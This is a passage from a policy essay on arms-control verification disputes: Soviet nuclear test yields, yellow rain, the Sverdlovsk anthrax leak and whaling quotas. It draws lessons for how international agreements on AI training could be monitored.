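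In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the United States had called a Soviet violation likely because it could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that Moscow was complying. This put the burden of proof on Moscow. Anthropic put the same burden on itself in its May 2025 decision, but there the doubt led only to stricter safeguards. Doubt can justify a precaution, but it doesn't show that a country has broken a treaty.

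### The case for suspecting Moscow

People who believed the Soviet Union was cheating had some good arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from a conservative research institute, points to the timing of the first correction. Estimates had put Soviet tests at around 300 kilotons. The Carter administration, which wanted a complete test ban and no confrontation, then introduced a correction that brought the estimates within the legal limit, although no American had measured anything at the Soviet site in the meantime. On this view, it was the Carter administration that let its political aims influence its reading of the data.

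The Heritage paper adds that within a year Soviet tests again measured about twice the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew markedly a couple of years after the treaty was signed. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have been over it. A government that learned its rival had begun adjusting every reading downward might well have been tempted to test bigger bombs.

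The correction also rested on indirect evidence, such as heat flow, the speed of seismic waves under Nevada and comparisons with waves that travel along the surface. As the table shows, a correction only 0.1 too large would have let a 200-kiloton test pass as legal. The Defense Department argued that this mattered militarily, telling the Senate in 1987 that most Soviet long-range missile warheads were then in the 500-kiloton range, so tests at 300 to 450 kilotons would be useful to their designers.

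Moscow did cheat on other agreements. In 1989, after years of denials, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The radar was a fair reason to doubt Soviet assurances about testing too.

### Why most seismologists disagreed

The growth in the size of Soviet tests had other possible explanations. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a similar pattern had occurred before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic site. The office thought the whole pattern of readings was better evidence than any single test.

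Even with a perfect correction, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will be estimated at more than 150, because every measurement has random error. American officials described their method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95 percent of the time. With errors that large, a country that conducted 20 tests exactly at the limit would have a 92 percent chance of at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. Only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 were estimated at more than 150 kilotons, depending on the estimation method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many were estimated above 150.

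Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976 to 1986. Using a correction of 0.35 and, where they could, surface waves as well as P waves, they got yields of 140 to 161 kilotons, averaging 150. The narrow spread is more persuasive than the average, because a wrong correction would shift all six estimates up or down together but leave them just as close to one another. It is hard to see why the largest Soviet tests would cluster like this unless Moscow was observing some limit, although the estimates alone could not prove that the limit was 150 kilotons.

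Sykes supported a test ban, so a sceptic could have suspected him of bias. It is harder to suspect Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory of the same bias, because it designed American nuclear weapons and needed tests to do so. Livermore had little to gain from finding that Moscow was complying, since this would strengthen the case for further restrictions. Its statisticians concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons, and a senior Livermore scientist publicly told the Senate so in February 1987. In *Physics Today* that August, Evernden and Marsh attributed incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to account for geology.

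The administration replied that the method was too inaccurate to rule out cheating. Robert Barker, a Defense Department official, told senators that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been 300. That was possible, but it made cheating sound easier than it was. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the method would estimate a 300-kiloton test at 150 or less only about once in 40 times. Two such tests would both be estimated that low once in 1,600 times, and three once in 64,000. The method would be just as likely to estimate a 300-kiloton test at 600 or more.

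This calculation is right only if the errors are random. An error in the correction affects every test in the same direction, and a government that knew about it could exploit it repeatedly. To rule out such an error, the United States needed to record at least one explosion of independently known yield at the Soviet site.

### The missing calibration

The negotiators of 1974 had foreseen uncertainty about yields, and they agreed that once both countries had ratified the treaty, each would reveal the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct area of its test sites. But senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the American estimates of Soviet yields, and those estimates remained uncertain partly because the data would not be exchanged until ratification. Even the exchange would not have satisfied everyone, because the 1974 text gave neither country a way to check the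 other's figures.

The Reagan administration proposed to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed that CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists could do equally well, without foreign technicians at every test, if they calibrated the Soviet site and combined several types of seismic wave.

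CORRTEX depends on advance notice and the host's cooperation, so it can't detect a secret test and would be useless for monitoring a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that some officials liked it for this reason. Neither is neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But they also quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban. His account is stronger evidence because he was describing people on his own side. He wrote in 1988 that people in government who hoped to slow further restrictions saw the method's limitations as "virtues".

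In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods at each other's test sites, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in September.

According to figures in the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured it at 140, within the limit. American officials replied that the test had clearly been below the threshold. They were probably right, since a reading of 163 is well within the expected error for a test of 140. But they had been unwilling to allow for such errors when measuring Soviet tests in Kazakhstan.

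The experiment in Kazakhstan supported the seismologists. Sykes and his colleague Göran Ekström used distant recordings to estimate the explosion at about 115 kilotons, close to the on-site measurements that reached the press. The US government refused to release the official data, although the Soviet government apparently had no objection. The following year a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. For four of the more recent ones, measurements from a seismic array in Norway agreed with the published yields to within 30 percent.

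### Did science settle the dispute?

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped referring to a "likely" violation and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, which left open whether the evidence had been right. In June, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol. For a test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it allowed the other country to measure the explosion with cables at the site and use designated seismic stations inside the testing country. For a test above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to examine the site. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test a month later, before the treaty formally took effect, so nobody used the protocol to check a Soviet explosion.

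The joint experiment gave American scientists their first Soviet explosion with an independently measured yield, which let them check the correction directly. But the evidence was already strong. American seismologists had known since the 1960s that they needed a correction, and Livermore's findings were public 18 months before the experiment. The administration still repeated its charge, and changed its language only after Gorbachev had opened the test site to Americans and the Cold War was ending. By then both governments wanted to ratify the treaty, and the administration could do so without admitting that the charge had been wrong. Better evidence made the charge harder to defend, but relations between the two governments probably had more influence on when the administration dropped it.

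The political scientist Nancy Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification*, which shares its title with van der Vink and Paine's article, examines this kind of dispute in test-ban talks from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. As Daley summarises her argument, technical evidence limits what people can reasonably claim, but it does not determine how much verification is adequate. Political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use real uncertainty to get the outcome they already wanted.

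The American standard for measuring the yield of Soviet tests changed in a way that fits this argument. In 1974 the Nixon administration considered accuracy within a factor of two adequate. By the late 1980s the Reagan administration was asking for a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for its CORRTEX instrument. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people thought the administration had chosen the new standard to match the instrument.

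Officials have also defined effective verification in terms of military consequences. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. An occasional test at 170 kilotons would hardly matter under that definition. James Baker, who was secretary of state under Bush, added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations. Under his requirement, even a few ambiguous readings just above the limit would be important.

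Gallagher's example is cavity decoupling. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, it puts much less pressure on the rock and produces a weaker seismic signal. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, the signal was about 70 times weaker than from a normal explosion of the same size. Opponents of a complete test ban could therefore say truthfully that Moscow might hide a test, and they tended to assume that everything would go well for the evader. Supporters emphasised how hard hiding one would be. By a common rule of thumb, full decoupling in salt takes a cavity about 50 metres across for a one-kiloton bomb and more than 100 metres across for ten kilotons. The evader would also have to dispose of the excavated salt unnoticed and keep radioactive gas from escaping.

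Nearly all the experts the Office of Technology Assessment consulted agreed that the United States could monitor tests above 10 kilotons, even if Moscow was determined to cheat. For smaller tests, their estimates of the lowest yield that a good network inside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. The estimates differed partly because the experts disagreed about which inspection terms Moscow would accept and how much confidence the United States needed, though a senator who heard only the numbers might have attributed the difference to geology alone.

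The same argument came up again in October 1999, when the Senate considered a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The CIA had concluded that it could not monitor low-level Russian tests accurately enough to ensure compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA*. The Senate rejected the treaty that month.

Gallagher's argument still allows that some standards are more reasonable than others. A method that can't distinguish 150 kilotons from 470 is inadequate for a 150-kiloton limit, whatever a government's politics. But the negotiators of 1974 could have left much less room for dispute by agreeing on a procedure for setting the correction and on how many readings above 150, and how far above, would count as a breach. They left both decisions to the governments that would later accuse each other.

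### Shared methods before a treaty

While Washington and Moscow argued about yields, another group of seismologists was working on a global monitoring system. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva had set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from Western, communist and neutral countries. The group worked out how national seismic stations could share data, and in a 1984 trial more than 30 countries exchanged measurements. Two years later the conference agreed to exchange more detailed recordings by satellite.

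The group continued through years in which a complete test ban had little prospect of success. When diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s, they adopted many of the group's ideas. Governments had appointed the scientists, so the group was not strictly independent. But it wasn't ruling on whether anyone had broken a treaty, so the governments had less reason to want a particular answer. The governments also kept the right to decide whether the system would be adequate. That probably helped the group survive, but it also left senators free to decide in 1999 that the system was inadequate.

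Daley proposes something similar for AI. Government agencies, AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would test possible monitoring systems before governments commit to treaty positions. They would measure what a system can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it reveals. They would agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose their funding, have others repeat the tests and publish margins of error. A government that later demanded more access would have to point to tested evidence. Daley admits that the Group of Scientific Experts is an imperfect model, because it took two decades and built on existing arms control institutions. He wants short cycles that could begin as unofficial exercises or parallel national ones.

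The history of the Nevada formula suggests testing early whether a formula for estimating training runs is accurate in each country. Suppose inspectors estimate the size of a run from a data centre's electricity use, with a formula fitted to American chips. If Chinese chips need twice as much electricity for the same calculations, an honest Chinese run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, will look like 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspectors could discover this by measuring a few runs of known size in each country. If they do so before either government accuses the other of cheating, neither will have an accusation to defend when the correction is set.

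Test runs like these would help much less with a capability threshold, because no model's dangerous abilities are known exactly, so none could serve as the standard. Evaluators from both countries could still test the same model separately and compare their conclusions, which would at least show how much of their disagreement comes from differences in method.

Some of this work would involve secrets that neither government wants to publish. Daley would give that work to a panel with security clearances or one that both sides trust, and publish only the conclusions and the range of uncertainty. He concedes that the results won't reassure anyone who distrusts the panel. The Joint Verification Experiment needed no such panel, because each country took measurements with its own instruments.

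## Yellow rain and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak: reviewers without access

Distant instruments could record a Soviet nuclear test, but they can't show what is growing in a laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 nevertheless bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) for hostile use. Members may keep the same germs for peaceful or protective work, such as making vaccines, so whether a laboratory's anthrax is legal depends on its purpose.

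The convention has no standing inspectorate. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the early 1980s, governments had not agreed on how to investigate an accusation. Around that time, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention in two episodes. The evidence in both was fragmentary, and the best-known outside reviewer of both was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson.

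### The yellow rain charge

After the communist victory in Laos in 1975, refugees began to report that aircraft were dropping poison on their villages. Most were Hmong, a mountain people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists. Many described a yellow liquid that fell like rain and left sticky spots. By the end of 1981, the reports covered 260 attacks in Laos and at least 6,500 deaths (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan.

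On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, announced that the United States had physical evidence. A laboratory had found three trichothecenes, toxins made by moulds, in material from Southeast Asia. American analysts thought Laos and Vietnam couldn't mass-produce such toxins, so they concluded that Moscow had supplied them.

The physical evidence was a single sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia, tested once by one laboratory. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, traced the sample's history through declassified documents. A Thai army officer had handed it to an American official in March 1981. It reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill, but the soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying or chemical shells. An American government doctor who examined patients there blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly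 battle fatigue. The sample reached the University of Minnesota in July, with a note that mould had been seen on it.

Army specialists thought it "ill-advised" to publish the result before anyone had confirmed it. A State Department official advised Haig to keep it from the press for a few days, as part of a strategy for "securing the maximum impact from this issue". He and Haig may both have sincerely believed the charge. But once Haig had made it publicly, his government's reputation was at stake whenever it interpreted a later test.

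### Laboratories and interviews

The Minnesota laboratory later reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. A laboratory at Rutgers University found them in a yellow powder. The quantities were tiny, and such tests could easily give false positives or false negatives. Meselson also objected that the Minnesota laboratory had analysed more than 250 control samples, from places or people with no reported attack, but only a small fraction of those results had become public.

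The US Army spent about a year developing a test it trusted and then examined more than 80 samples from alleged attacks. It found no trichothecenes in any of them, including a powder in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported relatively large amounts. Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood and urine. French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either.

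Supporters of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down in storage. They could cite an American naval researcher who found that trichothecenes react with plant material and disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. That might explain the negative results, but it makes the original positive result harder to explain, because the leaves from Cambodia were about four months old when they reached Minnesota.

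The refugee interviews had problems too. According to Tucker, American officials asked leading questions and let Hmong military leaders choose whom they met. Refugees who hoped for asylum in the West had a reason to give the answers the officials seemed to want. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist who worked with Meselson and was married to him, reviewed records of 217 interviews. Only 8 percent of interviewees had mentioned bloody vomiting, and only five had described all the symptoms in Haig's report to Congress. A joint State and Defense department team returned to the camps between 1983 and 1985, questioned some of the same refugees again, and found little or no confirmation.

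### Bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a sample of yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Government laboratories in other countries confirmed this. Investigators eventually examined more than 50 samples of yellow spots and powder, and every one was mostly pollen.

American officials said the Soviet Union must have added the pollen on purpose, to keep the toxin in victims' lungs. An Army intelligence analyst called it a "very clever mixture". This looks like a motivated reading, because nobody had predicted pollen and finding it should have made officials less confident, but they treated it as further evidence of Soviet skill.

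Meselson asked where the pollen might have come from. In 1983 he and a botanist described the spots over the telephone to Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale University, who said they sounded like bee faeces. Unlike the official account, this idea was easy to test:

- The pollen grains were empty husks, as they are after a bee has digested them.
- The pollen came from Southeast Asian plants that bees visit.
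- Neighbouring spots on the same leaf contained different mixtures of pollen, which would be strange if they had come from one tank.
- The dried spots did not readily turn into dust, so they would have been a poor way to get toxin into anyone's lungs.

It was unclear whether bees could produce anything like a shower until March 1984, when Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees do it in Thailand. Swarms flying too high to be easily noticed dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. Villagers in eastern China had reported similar showers in 1976. They also called them yellow rain, and some suspected poison from the air until Chinese scientists identified the spots as bee faeces.

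Outsiders did not prove the American government wrong on their own, because government scientists in Britain and the United States discovered the pollen and failed to find the toxins. Meselson and his colleagues worked out what the pollen meant and published their explanation, which the American government had no wish to do. The administration was still repeating the charge in 1987, and according to Tucker the government had not withdrawn it by 2001.

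### What defenders of the charge maintain

Several of the American analysts stood by their conclusion when Tucker interviewed them between 1996 and 2000. They pointed out that bees live throughout the region, but reports of yellow rain came only from places where Soviet-backed governments were fighting rebels. The reports also matched secret intelligence about military operations surprisingly well. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Poison War* stressed that hospitals and relief camps thousands of miles apart had seen similar after-effects. Reports of lethal attacks fell sharply in 1983, which officials attributed to American pressure. Meselson replied that reports would also fall if the refugees had been mistaken and American interviewers had stopped accepting everything they heard.

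The bee finding explains the yellow spots, but it doesn't rule out an attack on the Hmong with some other chemical, which many military analysts at the time thought had happened. Katz and Singer later reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified American documents and interviewed 48 experts for *Can an attribution assessment be made*. They concluded that the evidence strongly supported some use of chemical or biological weapons, but that a definitive judgement was impossible.

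An early visit to the alleged attack sites might have settled much of the dispute over yellow rain. The UN General Assembly voted for an investigation in December 1980, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let the investigators in. The investigators had to rely on interviews with refugees, and reported two years later that they could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss them.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

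In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million that was closed to most foreigners. When the news reached the West early in 1980, Moscow attributed the deaths to meat from infected animals that private traders had sold illegally. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak of anthrax spores from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the south of the city. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports that satellite images and intercepted messages from the time suggested roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

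The CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence, and he was doubtful. Much of it was second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The timing was also odd, because new cases had appeared for about six weeks, while the best estimate then was that people fall ill two to six days after inhaling anthrax. American analysts therefore proposed that a cloud of spores had killed the first victims and contaminated meat the later ones.

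In 1986 Meselson went to Moscow and spoke to four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in April 1988 with a third colleague and presented their account to more than 200 specialists. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. They showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines and said that the victims' lungs had not been inflamed. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), Meselson called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks but asked for further study. According to Wampler and Blanton, he told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

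The Soviet account was persuasive partly because much of it was true. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. Doctors can hardly tell food-borne anthrax from the airborne kind by symptoms alone. But the Soviet side had chosen the photographs and the witnesses. Meselson could not ask for other tissue samples, visit the families or find out where the victims had been when they were infected. A reviewer who has only a party's own summary of its test results is in the same position.

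### Mapping the victims

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and in May 1992 he said that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Meselson's team arrived in June and returned in August 1993. They published their results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

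The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct them. It obtained a list of 68 people who had died and whose families were due compensation, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

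The team knew both where 66 of the 77 patients lived and where they worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. Fifty-seven of these locations fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three patients worked outside the strip but lived in it, bringing the total to 60 of the 66.

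Five of the patients normally lived and worked in other parts of the city, but all five had attended classes for army reservists at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the reservists went home each evening, so they were probably infected in the daytime that week.

The team then obtained wind records from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness, on 4 April, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed wind from that direction. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay further along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres from the compound.

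The cases extended 50 kilometres downwind, a pattern that contaminated meat was very unlikely to produce, though it might have caused a cluster around a market or a canteen. The sick animals, which had seemed to support the Soviet explanation, had apparently inhaled the same spores as the people. Russian pathologists who did autopsies in 1979 also published evidence that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores.

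The study also corrected the American account, which had blamed contaminated meat for the later deaths. If everyone was infected on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. That agrees with experiments in which spores survived in monkeys' lungs for weeks, so inhaled spores could explain the later deaths too.

The map could not show what Compound 19 had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated the size of the release from the death rate in a factory building 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2 percent of the workers died. Depending on how the animal experiments are read, the dose that would kill that share of people is either nine spores or about 150 times as many. The release could therefore have been anything from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, an amount that might have come from the defensive research that the convention allows. An American intelligence report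 had put it at up to ten kilograms, and American weapons experts ridiculed the new estimate. A former deputy head of the Soviet germ weapons programme later said that the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Yeltsin had already told President Bush that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, but in 1998 a Russian general was still denying that the compound had caused the outbreak.

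### Access or leanings?

Meselson was independent of both governments throughout. He was right about the yellow spots, which he and others could examine in their own laboratories, and about the bees, which he could watch in Thailand. He was wrong about Sverdlovsk as long as one of the accused controlled nearly all the evidence. He reached the right answer once he could choose what to look at and whom to ask. Independence protected him from pressure, but it could not supply the facts that Moscow was withholding. (A later section describes how much AI companies let their outside reviewers see.)

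His critics had a different explanation. Meselson had campaigned against biological weapons since the 1960s and had helped persuade President Nixon to give them up. The newspaper article *Bee-Feces Theory Still Has No Sting* called him one of the intellectual fathers of the 1972 convention and suggested that he couldn't accept that the Soviets would violate "his treaty". After his 1986 trip to Moscow, the State Department complained that he had not asked the Soviet doctors tough questions.

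His record fits this explanation well. In the 1980s he favoured the innocent explanation in both episodes. Somebody who always did so would have been right about yellow rain and wrong about Sverdlovsk, with or without access. Two episodes are not enough to separate the effects of access from those of a consistent preference for innocent explanations.

Other evidence suggests that Meselson's leaning played a smaller part. Three other American specialists who attended the 1988 meetings and later joined the investigation also thought the Soviet doctors had made a plausible case. They included Alexander Langmuir, a former head of epidemiology at the US Centers for Disease Control. Meselson also kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, which was risky if he mainly wanted to protect a conclusion. When the evidence went against his earlier view, he published it under his own name. On Kunda's account, most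 people with a leaning will accept a conclusion they don't favor if the evidence for it is overwhelming, and in Sverdlovsk only access could provide such evidence.

The drafters of an agreement can appoint reviewers whose leanings differ, since they can't reliably find reviewers with none, and they can write access into the text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors investigating an alleged attack may enter any area that could be affected, visit hospitals and refugee camps, take samples and interview victims. Negotiators drafted similar procedures for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put its military and commercial secrets at risk.

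## Whale quotas: a formula agreed before the data came in

The Soviet Union kept outside scientists away from Sverdlovsk for 13 years, whereas scientists from rival Antarctic whaling countries sat on one committee and worked from shared catch records. The whaling countries still used gaps in the evidence to keep quotas high for most of two decades. The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling, later adopted a formula under which the same gaps would lower the quotas.

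### One quota for four species

Under the whaling convention of 1946, factory ships in the Antarctic could take a combined 16,000 blue whale units a year. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in line with the oil each yielded. The fisheries scientist Sidney Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, traces the number to three government scientists who didn't know how many whales there were or what state the stocks were in. One of them admitted that "whaling will soon be a thing of the past" if the figure was too high.

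The Commission needed three quarters of the votes to change the limit. Any government could then exempt itself by objecting within 90 days. Others usually objected too, because none wanted to hunt less than its rivals.

A single limit for four species also hid what was happening to each. The Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LII* (1964) records 7,048 blue whales killed in the Antarctic in 1950/51 and 1,118 in 1961/62. Fin whales made up the difference, so the total in units stayed near 15,000, but catching them took much more work. In 1955/56, 257 catcher boats took 14,874 units in 58 days. Six years later, 261 more powerful boats needed about 115 days to take 15,253. The daily catch per boat had halved, though some of the extra days may have fallen in poorer parts of the season.

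### Doubt as a reason to carry on

Governments nominated the members of the Commission's Scientific Committee. By 1954 most of its scientists thought that fin whales were declining and that the stocks could sustain a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units. They recommended 14,500 because they expected the Commission to reject anything lower. They had mixed a political judgement into a scientific estimate, as the American panel did when it halved the correction for Soviet nuclear tests.

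The Dutch scientist E. J. Slijper would not fully support even that. Over the next few years he maintained that the evidence was too weak for any recommendation. His colleagues conceded in 1957 that they had "no conclusive proof" of a heavy decline but thought the balance of evidence justified a warning.

Slijper's position suited his government. The Netherlands had only one factory ship, so it couldn't adapt to a smaller quota by retiring one ship and running the rest at full capacity. Holt nevertheless sees only slight circumstantial evidence of dishonesty and notes that Slijper brought more scientific material to the 1954 meeting than anyone else. Some of Slijper's doubts were reasonable. Scientists later discovered they had underestimated the ages of fin and blue whales by half, although the correct ages would have strengthened the case for a decline.

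One sincere dissenter could matter so much because the old limit stayed in force whenever the Commission failed to agree on a new one, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to protect the whales. In 1955 the Commission voted to reduce the limit to 14,500 units from the following year, but the Netherlands objected, and most of the other whaling countries followed. In 1958 all five countries with Antarctic fleets objected to the same figure, which restored a limit of 15,000.

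### Three scientists from outside

By 1960 Norway and the Netherlands had left the Commission in a dispute over shares of the quota, and the organisation was close to collapse. At Britain's suggestion, the remaining members agreed to ask three specialists in population dynamics (the mathematics of how animal numbers change) how many whales the fleets could take without shrinking the stocks. They also declared they would adjust the quota to match the findings by 31 July 1964.

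The Commission's chairman chose the three in consultation with the vice-chairman and the head of the Scientific Committee. They were supposed to come from countries that did not send fleets to the Antarctic. Douglas Chapman was American and Radway Allen worked in New Zealand. The third, Holt, was from Britain, which still had a fleet, but the governments accepted him because he worked for the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of the United Nations. Another British scientist, John Gulland, joined later. Their report would go to the Commission without passing through the Scientific Committee. Japan disliked this and supported the plan only in principle.

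The three first had more than a million items of data put onto punch cards. The whaling countries then failed to release £8,000 for a meeting in time, which delayed the work by at least a year.

In the summer of 1963 the committee reported that blue whales and humpbacks were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. It estimated that whalers could take about 5,000 fin whales a year, or 2,500 units, without reducing the stock. They had killed 18,668 in the season just ended. If they stopped hunting fin whales after one more season, the stock could recover in about 11 years and then support a catch of 20,000 a year. If they kept taking more than 5,000 a year, the stock would be nearly extinct within 10 to 20 years.

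The Commission responded by setting a limit of 10,000 units.

| Season | Limit (blue whale units) | Reported catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1950/51 | 16,000 | 16,413 |
| 1955/56 | 15,000 | 14,874 |
| 1960/61 | suspended | 16,434 |
| 1961/62 | suspended | 15,253 |
| 1962/63 | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | none agreed | about 7,000 |
| 1965/66 | 4,500 | 4,089 |
| 1966/67 | 3,500 | 3,511 |
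| 1967/68 | 3,200 | 2,804 |

(The figure for 1964/65 is a calculation from the national shares that Holt reports.)

At the 1964 meeting, a few weeks before the Commission's self-imposed deadline, the whaling countries voted down every large cut and the other members refused to vote for a small one, so the season had no official limit. The four countries still whaling agreed among themselves on 8,000 units, according to *International Whaling Statistics No. LVI* (Jahn, Bergersen and Vangstein, 1965). The FAO said it would stop helping if its science served only "the more efficient destruction of the resource". The following year, the Norwegian chairman of the Scientific Committee resigned because the Commission kept ignoring its advice.

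By then, uncertainty was no longer much of an excuse. Even the Japanese scientists' higher estimates of the sustainable catch of fin whales were below the limit in force. The whaling countries now argued openly that the convention required the Commission to consider the industry's interests. Independent review had made the evidence harder to dispute, but the Commission still lacked the votes to act on it.

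For 1967/68 the Commission finally set a limit within the range that its scientists thought the stocks could sustain, then 3,100 to 3,600 units. This was seven years after it had asked for advice and three years after its own deadline. The outside scientists deserve only part of the credit, because much of the reduction was in quota that the fleets could not fill anyway. As the table shows, the fleets caught less than the limit in most seasons from 1962/63 onwards, although they reached it in 1966/67. The scientists had also been too optimistic. Holt writes that the stocks were in a far worse state than he and his colleagues had imagined.

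Bias was only part of the reason for the delay. In the 1970s the mathematician Colin Clark showed that overhunting could be profitable even for an industry that understood the science perfectly. If a whale stock grows by 4 percent a year and money invested elsewhere earns 10 percent, an owner interested only in profit will kill the whales and invest the proceeds.

### The New Management Procedure

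In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The Commission rejected the halt but dropped the blue whale unit and began setting limits for each species. In 1975 it adopted a fixed rule for setting these limits, the New Management Procedure.

The rule assumed that a stock produces its largest sustainable catch when it is at 60 percent of its size before whaling. It sorted stocks into three categories:

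- Protection stocks, below 54 percent of their original size. Nobody could hunt these commercially.
- Sustained management stocks, between 54 and 72 percent.
- Initial management stocks, above 72 percent.

For any stock at 60 percent or more, whalers could take up to nine tenths of the largest sustainable catch. As a stock declined from 60 to 54 percent, the limit fell steeply towards zero.

Suppose a stock now has 50,000 whales and its largest sustainable catch is 1,000 a year. If it originally had 80,000, it is at 62.5 percent of its original size and whalers may take 900. If it originally had 100,000, it is at 50 percent and they may take none. Nobody had counted the whales before the hunt began, so scientists had to work backwards from old catches and an assumed rate of breeding. Two competent scientists could easily arrive at original sizes of 80,000 and 100,000.

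In 1971 most of the Scientific Committee estimated the sustainable catch of fin whales at 1,100 units, while the Japanese members estimated it at between 1,950 and 2,300. The Soviet members wanted to recommend a figure in between. By then, Japan and the Soviet Union were the only countries with large whaling fleets in the Antarctic.

The New Management Procedure gave no method for resolving such disagreements. When the Scientific Committee couldn't calculate a sustainable catch for Antarctic minke whales in the late 1970s, the Commission relied on estimates of the catch that would leave the stock no smaller after a year. In a declining stock, that number also falls each year, so it offers little protection. Many stocks never received a category, and the tables in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) still mark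 unclassified stocks with a dash.

The Commission had agreed on the rule in advance but left its inputs open to dispute. In 1982 it voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. According to Hammond and Donovan, one reason was that scientific uncertainty made it impossible to calculate safe limits with the available methods.

### The Revised Management Procedure

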